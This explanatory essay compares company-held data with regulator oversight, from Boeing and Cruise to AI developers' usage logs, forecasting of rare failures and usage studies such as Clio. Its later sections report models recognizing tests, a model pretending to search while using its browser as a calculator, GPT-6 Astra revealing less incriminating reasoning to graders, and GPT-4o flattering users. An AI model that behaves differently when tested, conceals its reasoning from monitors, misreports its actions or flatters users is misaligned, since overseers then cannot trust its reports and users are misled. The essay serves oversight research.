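The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, check on its behalf that the company's designs meet FAA requirements. Boeing continues to pay them. The FAA certified the 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had tested how a pilot would cope if MCAS activated by mistake. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four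 seconds. Boeing didn't share the test result with the FAA or airlines, and no rule required it to.

Some of the authorized representatives had the same information and could have closed the gap, but they didn't pass it on. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and bad sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes, but the concerns never reached the FAA. Another had agreed in 2013 with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would attract less scrutiny from the agency.

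This came out only after two crashes and a congressional investigation. The committee held five hearings, sent 12 letters requesting records and received an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Whistleblowers also came forward. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS and gives the FAA more say over which company employees may act on the agency's behalf.

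The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames "regulatory capture" at the FAA. Some of its language is prosecutorial, but it cites specific documents and test results, which show two different failures. The first is that the FAA didn't know a simulator result existed, so it could not have acted on it, however hostile it was to Boeing. The second is that in other cases the agency's own experts found a Boeing design unsafe, and their managers overruled them in the company's favor. Those experts already had the information, so better disclosure by Boeing would have made little difference.

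### Cruise's account of a crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had the taxi's video and sensor logs, and by the next morning its staff knew about the dragging. They met several agencies that day but did not mention it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) maintained that it had seen the video only up to the stop and had learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise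 disputed this. But a poor connection can't explain why Cruise's written reports to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging.

The DMV obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty, and in November it admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

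Since 2021, the federal regulator had required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, but it relied on each company to describe the crash. The 2024 settlement required more detailed reports for at least two years, but only from Cruise. In April 2025, California proposed broader reporting requirements for all operators.

The regulators found out fairly quickly because they had more than one source. The crash had badly injured a woman in the middle of a city, so they knew it had happened, and several agencies could compare what Cruise had told them. If a chatbot's bad advice sends someone to hospital, there may be no scene to investigate, and the only agency involved may not know that a chatbot played a part.

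### Meta and the 2020 election studies

The fourth case involves researchers rather than a regulator. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, invited outside academics to study how its platforms affected the US presidential election. As safeguards, the academics took no money from Meta, filed their research plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' content. Meta couldn't block a result it disliked.

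In one experiment, the team gave a random group of users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

Only Meta's employees could handle the raw data, and the academics depended on them to learn what data they could ask for. Michael Wagner, a communication scholar whom the project invited as an observer, described this in *Science* in 2023 when the first papers came out. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model.

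A year later, Bagchi and colleagues showed why this mattered in a letter to the same journal. Around the election, Facebook had made dozens of emergency changes to its ordinary feed, partly to reduce misinformation. They estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by about a quarter. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that showed unusually little untrustworthy news, and its results may not hold for the feed people see in other years. Meta had announced some of the measures at the time, so they weren't secret like Boeing's simulator test. But the company could still change one of the two feeds being compared while the experiment was running.

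No US law followed. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022 before any of the papers appeared, gives approved researchers a right to request data from large platforms.

### What studies of AI policy have found

The research on AI companies' influence is newer and depends more on opinion. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, most of them in the United States. They didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

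In nine of the interviews, experts named information management as an important channel of industry influence. The term covers withholding information from policymakers, controlling access to it, sharing it selectively and giving false or misleading accounts. Experts more often brought up agenda-setting (15 interviews), direct advocacy such as lobbying (13) and influence over academics (10). Flooding came up in only one interview, with the mild example of many companies sending comments on a government framework for managing AI risk.

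The experts gave several examples of companies withholding information. OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies disclosed little about their training data. Some companies said they didn't know how their data suppliers treated workers, an excuse that outsiders can't easily check, as in Dye's model. The experts also complained that companies pick favorable examples of AI use to suggest that regulation is less necessary.

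Nine out of 17 doesn't measure how often any of this happens. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most, and this probably suggested some of the answers. Apart from the hand-picked success stories, the examples are about how companies build models, so they offer little evidence that companies use their conversation logs to influence policy.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news coverage instead. They drew up a taxonomy of 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The most common were attempts to control the story, above all the claim that regulation stifles innovation, followed by breaches and disputed interpretations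 of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law.

Withholding data could still be a serious problem, because journalists can quote an executive who attacks red tape but can't report on a test result they have never heard of. The choice of events also skews the study toward public argument, since companies come to summits and negotiations to make their case. The study is better evidence of the range of tactics than of how common each one is. A case that fits a pattern also doesn't show that the company got the policy it wanted.

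### Why reliance is not the same as capture

Agencies would often make worse rules if they refused to use industry's information. In an interview that Wagner cites, an EPA official defended early meetings with companies by saying that the agency would otherwise be "writing rules that are ridiculous" because it didn't understand what it was regulating. The same is true of AI, where the companies employ many of the people who know how the largest models work.

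Wei and colleagues therefore call a policy captured only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Lobbying that fails, or that leads a regulator to adopt a good rule, does not count as capture. Most of the experts they interviewed did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. At the time, the United States, the UK and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI.

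It is hard to decide what the public interest requires. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, some of which conflict. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro considers the 2010 BP oil spill a clear case of capture, because the industry had considerable influence over the agency and the agency failed completely to protect the public. It is harder to judge an agency that adopts a policy the industry likes when respectable arguments also support that policy. Capture can also be a matter of degree. Von Knebel uses an existing distinction between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak capture, in which the rules achieve much less than they could have.

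Regulators can rely heavily on company data without being captured by the companies. The FDA ran none of the 74 antidepressant trials, yet it reached a much less favorable view of them than the journals did, because it received every trial, knew in advance what each was supposed to measure and had its own staff review the results. California's DMV depended on Cruise for the video, and Cruise misled it, but the DMV suspended the company's permits less than two weeks after getting the whole recording.

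Von Knebel asks how regulators should deal with companies, since they can't avoid doing so. Some remedies are simple. Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they receive, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Canada's energy regulator pays nonprofit groups and individuals to prepare evidence and appear at hearings, which helps counter the kind of imbalance Wagner found at the EPA.

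The FDA's method would be harder to apply to records of AI use. A drug trial takes months and needs hundreds of patients, so a company can't easily run one in secret. But a developer can search its logs for harmful advice in an afternoon, try several definitions of "harmful" and keep the one that gives the lowest figure. Unless the regulator chooses the definition beforehand, it won't know how many other figures the developer calculated.

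## What live traffic shows that outside tests cannot

Anyone who can use a chatbot can test it by asking thousands of questions and grading the answers. Researchers have found many failures this way without seeing the developer's logs. But these tests are tiny compared with a day's traffic, models can often recognize them, and they can't show how users respond when a company changes the model. A developer's records help with all three problems, although OpenAI had plenty of records in April 2025 and still released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

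### Failures too rare for a small test

Suppose a model gives dangerous drug advice in 1 of every 100,000 exchanges, and an outside tester asks it 10,000 ordinary questions. The tester has about a 10% chance of finding even one case, because the chance that every answer is safe is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%.

| Exchanges examined | Expected number of cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
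| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

By the statistical rule of three, if a failure never occurs in *n* independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/*n*. After 10,000 safe answers, the tester can rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

A service with 2.5 billion messages a day, about what ChatGPT handled in mid-2025, would produce about 25,000 of these dangerous answers every day. The developer could run an accurate automated grader over a random sample of 10 million exchanges and expect to find about 100 such answers. That is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20% and to see what the users had asked.

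Testers are more likely to find a failure if they ask harder questions, but this is a poor way to measure how common the failure is. OpenAI tests its models on requests that made earlier ones misbehave, and warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. The two rates may even move in opposite directions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares OpenAI's test scores with real use of ChatGPT. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers.

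Making a sample larger doesn't correct its bias. Suppose the dangerous drug advice appears only in very long conversations, which supply 1% of all exchanges, and the model gets 1 in 1,000 of those exchanges wrong. The overall rate is still 1 in 100,000. But a tester who asks a million questions, each in a new chat, will never see the failure and will infer from the rule of three that its rate is probably below 3 in a million.

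Company logs can be biased too. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, but they excluded users who had opted out of model improvement, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and all API traffic. A pharmacy's chatbot that used the API would not have been in the sample, even if it ran on the same model.

### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offered a partial substitute for scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, relied on the fact that a model may answer the same question differently each time. If a model asked how to make chlorine gas refuses 99 times out of 100 and explains it once, a single test will probably record a refusal. Repeating the question many times shows that it has about a 1% chance of getting the instructions, which Jones and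 colleagues call the question's elicitation probability.

The researchers found that each time the number of questions rises tenfold, the highest elicitation probability increases and its logarithm shrinks toward zero by about the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 questions elicits the behavior 1 time in 10,000 (a base-10 logarithm of −4), and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so 1 time in 100 (−2). The logarithm has halved, so the forecast for 10,000 questions is −1, or 1 time in 10. For 100,000 questions it is −0.5, or about 1 time in 3. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it.

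To check the method, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 questions asking for instructions to make each of several dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% did. The forecasts were too low, the more dangerous kind of error, about a third of the time, compared with 72% of the time for a simpler method.

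A forecast within a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is much better than concluding from 900 refusals that a model is safe. The researchers tested forecasts for traffic up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set. They expect the pattern to continue beyond that, but checking would take millions or billions of questions.

An outsider can use this method, though it may mean asking each question hundreds of times. It is harder to make the test questions resemble the ones people will really ask. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and suggested that developers could build suitable test sets from past usage or small trials with real users. Without logs, an outsider can forecast how a model will handle many more questions like the ones they thought to ask.

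### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

For a long time OpenAI had the logs it needed to study users in mental health crises but did not look for such users. For their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2025, the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, so in Dye's terms OpenAI had no measurement of either to hide.

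OpenAI published its first estimates that October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a very small percentage of them was a lot of people.

| Possible signs | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
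| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap because one person can show several of these signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

An outsider would find it very hard to produce this table. A researcher who persuaded 1,000 random users to hand over a week of chats could expect to find 0.7 people with signs of psychosis or mania, and people with those signs might be the least willing to take part.

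To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and searched its traffic for matches. Even a good detector makes many mistakes when the cases are rare. Suppose 100 of a million messages (0.01%) are real cases, and a detector finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 messages. More than nine in ten of its flags would then be false. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. The post doesn't give the detector's error rates, so readers can't judge how far off the estimates might be. OpenAI says they may "change materially" as its methods improve.

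OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesired responses in real traffic by about 65% in conversations about suicide or severe mental illness, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates before and after the update. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave very different numbers of people with bad answers. OpenAI also used its own guidelines to define which responses were undesired. When clinicians rated a separate set of responses, they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

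These estimates can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill, because they have no comparison group and many people with these symptoms would have had them anyway. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5–15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's, since it covers everyone prone to delusions, while OpenAI's covers only people who show signs of psychosis in a particular week.

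The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters could establish what happened to these people, which OpenAI's percentages can't show, but not how many more there were.

### Models that recognize a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model read 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and answered questions such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or a live service. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. A score of 0.89 means the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic,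 Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

This is probably an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since the researchers asked them directly. Recognizing a test also doesn't prove that a model will behave differently in it. Li and colleagues also had to use public transcripts, which are unlikely to match any one company's traffic.

OpenAI could use its own traffic to compare real conversations with test runs. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations and test runs. It labeled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It gave the same label to 99–100% of the runs from six groups of ordinary tests, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

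### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's answer is to build tests out of real conversations. Its researchers described an early version in December 2025, under the name production evaluations, and Williams and colleagues published a fuller one, deployment simulation, in June 2026. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
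2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and use automated graders to count the known kinds.
4. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. This check was easier than normal use of the method because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Li and colleagues found that a model leaves traces in a conversation it writes. These traces affect how realistic other models find the conversation, and they remain even after another model has rewritten the last several messages. But when OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to continue GPT-5.2's conversations, GPT-5.4's reasoning showed awareness of a test about as rarely as in real use (2.7 versus 2.2 times per 100,000 answers).

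OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Across three launches, 13 of the measured rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the hard prompts correctly predicted 7.

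For GPT-5.4, the researchers also registered a prediction that the simulation would be more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model, but the results didn't support this. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but made some large errors on the others. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation also predicted that answers encouraging emotional reliance would fall slightly, from 12.6 to 10.6 per 100,000, but they rose to 32.1. Williams and colleagues blame most of the largest errors on technical differences between the simulation and the live service, which they expect to be able to fix.

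Rare failures are still hard to detect, even with this much data. For a new kind of misbehavior, the researchers assumed their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 answers. A failure is nearly certain to appear that often only if it would appear about 20 times on average, or in roughly 1 in 35,000 answers. For known kinds, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A service with 2.5 billion messages a day could have 12,500 such failures daily, and the developer might learn of them only after release.

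Simulation is harder for agents because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that change. An unreleased model could also do real damage if it acted on live systems. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to simulate those systems' responses. In a test of realism, another model compared pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model access to the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

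By September 2026, OpenAI was using the method on its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra redid more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than its predecessor. OpenAI cautions that outside customers may use Codex differently. Some of the drop may also come from Astra disclosing less, because the graders looked for misbehavior in its written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information there.

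Outsiders can use the same method with public collections of chats, which gave less accurate but still informative forecasts. OpenAI concedes that developers "currently have stronger access to representative contexts than external auditors".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also run live experiments. If people use a chatbot more after an update, the cause could be the update, the school calendar or a news story. Randomly choosing which users get the update removes this doubt because developers can compare users with and without it over the same period.

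Outsiders can run experiments too, but rarely large ones. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of users who return the next day requires about 39,000 people in each group. That is less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A month-long study of the chatbot's emotional effects by OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 recruited participants.

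In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several reward signals score the model's answers in the last stage of training, and for this update the company added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A hypothetical example shows how such a signal can change which answer scores higher. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.64. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants flattery. OpenAI concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

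OpenAI then tested several candidate versions on a small share of users. A version known internally as HH won, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. It also did well on the company's standard behavior tests, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's staff were less happy with the update. Before each launch, experienced employees talk to the new model at length in what they call a "vibe check". OpenAI says some of them reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and OpenAI has the messages that could settle the matter. The company went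 ahead with the launch because users in the trial had liked the update.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users could learn very little about what had gone into the update. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality", but OpenAI made no formal announcement and later admitted that its release notes had said too little. Users did notice the flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, the update could also validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

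By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had seen enough. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The explanation came in stages:

- On April 29, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".
- On May 2, it disclosed the new reward signal, the favorable trial and the testers' doubts, and called the launch "the wrong call". It gave no figures for the size of the trial, users' preference for the update or the weight of the new signal.
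- In November, the Times reported that daily return visits had counted in HH's favor. It also reported that the version OpenAI had gone back to, known as GG, was itself one of the sycophantic ones. OpenAI had described that version in May as "more balanced", though Altman had said publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic.

The case weakens the claim that exclusive records give a company better knowledge. OpenAI had the ratings, the usage figures and a randomized trial, yet users with none of these noticed the sycophancy within days. The trial was no real check on the training, because both were based on what users liked in the moment. A sycophancy test would have been more useful, and it doesn't require private logs. Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

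On the other hand, outsiders could see that ChatGPT had become more flattering, but they depended on OpenAI and its employees to find out why. They might not have noticed a subtler change. If an update had made ChatGPT slightly more agreeable only to lonely people, those users would have had little to compare its behavior with.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It continued to train on usage data. When it released GPT-5 that August, it added a router to ChatGPT that selects which model answers each question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trains the router on signals including when users switch models and which responses they prefer.

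Return visits also remained important to OpenAI. A spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to them because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It is reasonable for a company to want to know that, but users also came back to HH. In October 2025, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

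## What companies publish about how their models are used

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have now all released studies of their own traffic. In August 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) had complained that AI companies gave the public no information about how people used their products. The studies typically report percentages, such as the share of conversations about coding. These percentages depend on which conversations the company counted and how a model sorted them, and they usually describe what people asked for, not whether the answers were good.

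### How Clio turns conversations into percentages

Anthropic studies its traffic with a system called Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a note on Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). The technical paper, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), also titled *Clio*, describes an analysis of a million conversations from October 17 to 24, 2024. If the woman with high blood pressure had asked Claude about ibuprofen that week, her question could have gone through these steps:

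1. Sampling: Anthropic drew random conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. It left out Team and Enterprise accounts and all API customers, so it could not have counted the same question to a pharmacy's chatbot.
2. Labeling: A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, described the task in each conversation in at most two sentences, without names or other identifying details. Hers might have read "check whether a painkiller is safe with blood pressure tablets".
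3. Grouping: Software turned each description into a list of 768 numbers, giving similar descriptions similar numbers, and sorted them into thousands of clusters.
4. Naming: A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read 50 descriptions from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside it, then wrote a title and summary.
5. Dropping: Clio discarded clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then removed any whose summaries contained private information.
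6. Merging and release: Claude combined the clusters into broader and broader categories. Anthropic published the ten largest, along with a selection of the small clusters.

Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of conversations, education more than 7% and business strategy nearly 6%. The woman's question would have been a tiny part of some broad category. The chart doesn't show whether Claude gave her safe advice, because the analysis classified conversations only by the task the user wanted done. Anthropic can use Clio to answer other questions about the same conversations, but it decides which questions to study and which answers to publish.

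The sampling method can change a result. In the sample of a million conversations, Anthropic weighted long and short ones equally. To compare languages, it sampled Claude's answers instead, which favors long conversations because they contain more answers. Suppose 90 people have short chats with two answers each, and 10 have long chats with 20 answers each. Long chats make up 10% of the conversations but 53% of the answers. The two methods would therefore give very different results to anyone worried about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

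Clio's labels seem fairly accurate. Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations and judged 96% of the summaries correct, with most errors in long conversations on several topics. They also had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right category. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful topics. Claude both wrote and sorted these chats, so real ones may be harder to sort.

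Rare problems can be hard to find with Clio. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can't prove that a behavior is absent and is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a million conversations might include about 100 such cases. If Clio sorted the million conversations into 5,000 clusters, the average cluster would hold 200, so the 100 cases could easily disappear into a larger group. The title of one real cluster, "Interpret and analyze dreams, consciousness, and altered states", doesn't show how many of those users were unwell.

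Anthropic can see more than it publishes. When its safety staff use Clio, they turn off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy check, and they can trace results to individual accounts. They found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines this way. Publishing results in that form would expose users, so Anthropic publishes a less detailed version.

Outsiders can check the method better than the results. The paper includes the prompts and puts the cost of a run at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so a university could rebuild most of the system and try it on public chats, but not on Claude's traffic. Anthropic also withholds the number of clusters, because an abuser could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. That is a good reason, but the number also affects which topics are visible. The paper also acknowledges that competition discourages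 companies from releasing usage data "even if it would be in the public interest".

### The OpenAI and Harvard study

Everyone who wrote the Clio paper worked at Anthropic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) was written by Harvard academics as well as OpenAI staff. It used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*. OpenAI's system stripped out personal details, and language models labeled the messages by topic, by whether they were about work and by what the user wanted.

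The main results were:

- About 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025.
- Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total. Work messages also increased, but more slowly.
- Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Computer programming was only 4.2% of messages.
- Some 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to do a task, and 11% expressed feelings or engaged in role-play.

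The study left out business and education accounts, users under 18 and people who were not logged in, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. These exclusions probably affect the results a good deal. If business accounts sent one message for every four from consumers, and 90% of the business messages concerned work, adding them would cut the share unrelated to work from 73% to about 60%. Including minors would probably also raise the share of messages about schoolwork. Even without minors, people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages, according to Harvard University (2025).

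No one on the team read users' messages, so the academics couldn't check the labels against them. An outside company held the data on users' jobs and backgrounds, and the researchers could run only queries approved in advance, with results for groups of at least 100 users. These limits protected users well, but they also meant that the academics were hardly better placed than anyone else to notice if a model kept mislabeling pleas for help as writing exercises.

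Some of the conclusions go beyond what the labels measure. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* says the study showed that ChatGPT creates economic value at work and at home, and the paper's abstract makes a similar claim about helping people with decisions. But counting requests for advice can't show whether the advice was useful.

In October 2026 OpenAI released more of its figures, as downloadable data on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries (*ChatGPT’s expanding world of work*, 2026). Economists can compare these with national statistics and look for trends that OpenAI hasn't mentioned, but they still can't relabel the conversations or add the business accounts.

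### Why coding is 4% of AI use or 35%

The share of conversations about coding varies widely between sources. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an Anthropic report in which computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. OpenAI's latest figure for ChatGPT is 4.6%, according to Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and found that coding accounted for 15–25% of conversations.

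| Source | What it counted | Share about coding |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations | 15–25% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Consumer ChatGPT messages, June 2025 | 4.2% |
| Anthropic's report | Claude.ai conversations, February 2026 | 35%, including mathematical tasks |
| OpenAI's figures, reported by Rijo | Consumer ChatGPT requests, 2026 | 4.6% |

Claude attracts more programmers, but that can't be the whole explanation. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, yet its share of coding is several times higher than in OpenAI's own sample. WildChat's volunteers used free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where people share machine learning models, so many were probably programmers. WildChat also covers an earlier period. In this case, OpenAI's sample is almost certainly the better guide to ordinary users.

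Figures from the same company can also be hard to compare. Work made up 27% of messages in the 2025 study. In October 2026, OpenAI put it at 32.2% of consumer requests, down from 51.6%, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). Combining the two series suggests that work had become more common since mid-2025, although the headline reports a decline. Both may be right, but OpenAI may also have changed what it counts.

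The choice of categories can hide a subject altogether. OpenAI's "practical guidance" and "seeking information" describe the kind of help people want, so a question about blood pressure tablets could go under either. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* instead sorted 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations, from an opt-in panel in the United States, into 28 subjects. Health was the largest, at about one conversation in ten. A regulator interested in medical advice would learn more from that figure than from OpenAI's three big categories, though people who agree to share a year of chats may not be typical.

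Companies also sort conversations into categories designed for studying jobs. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic matched conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, while Microsoft and OpenAI used broader work activities linked to the same database. These categories help economists study which jobs AI might change, but they are less useful for finding out how chatbots treat their users, such as lonely teenagers.

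Some products are also missing from these reports. Google's ATLAS report of July 2026 was broader than most, using 15 million conversations from products including the Gemini app, AI Mode in Search and the Gemini API (Nordqvist, 2026, *What Google's new AI study tells us*). The API carries operators' traffic, which both Clio's published results and the ChatGPT study left out.

Companies rarely publish figures on how much of their models' use involves politics or sex. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found no estimate of political content in the AI companies' reports it compared. Anthropic could have calculated one before the 2024 US election, when it had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting and then ran Clio on them. The share of each sample that Claude picked out would have been an estimate. Anthropic's paper reports that staff found mostly harmless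 questions and some banned campaign work, but not how common any of it was.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) criticizes recent reports from two companies for never mentioning erotic or pornographic content. The Clio paper was more open, at least in its safety section, which described a network of accounts using Claude for explicit role-play and a cluster of requests for an "uncensored novel" in which Anthropic's filters flagged only 60% of the conversations. Including these findings suggests that Anthropic was not publishing only flattering results.

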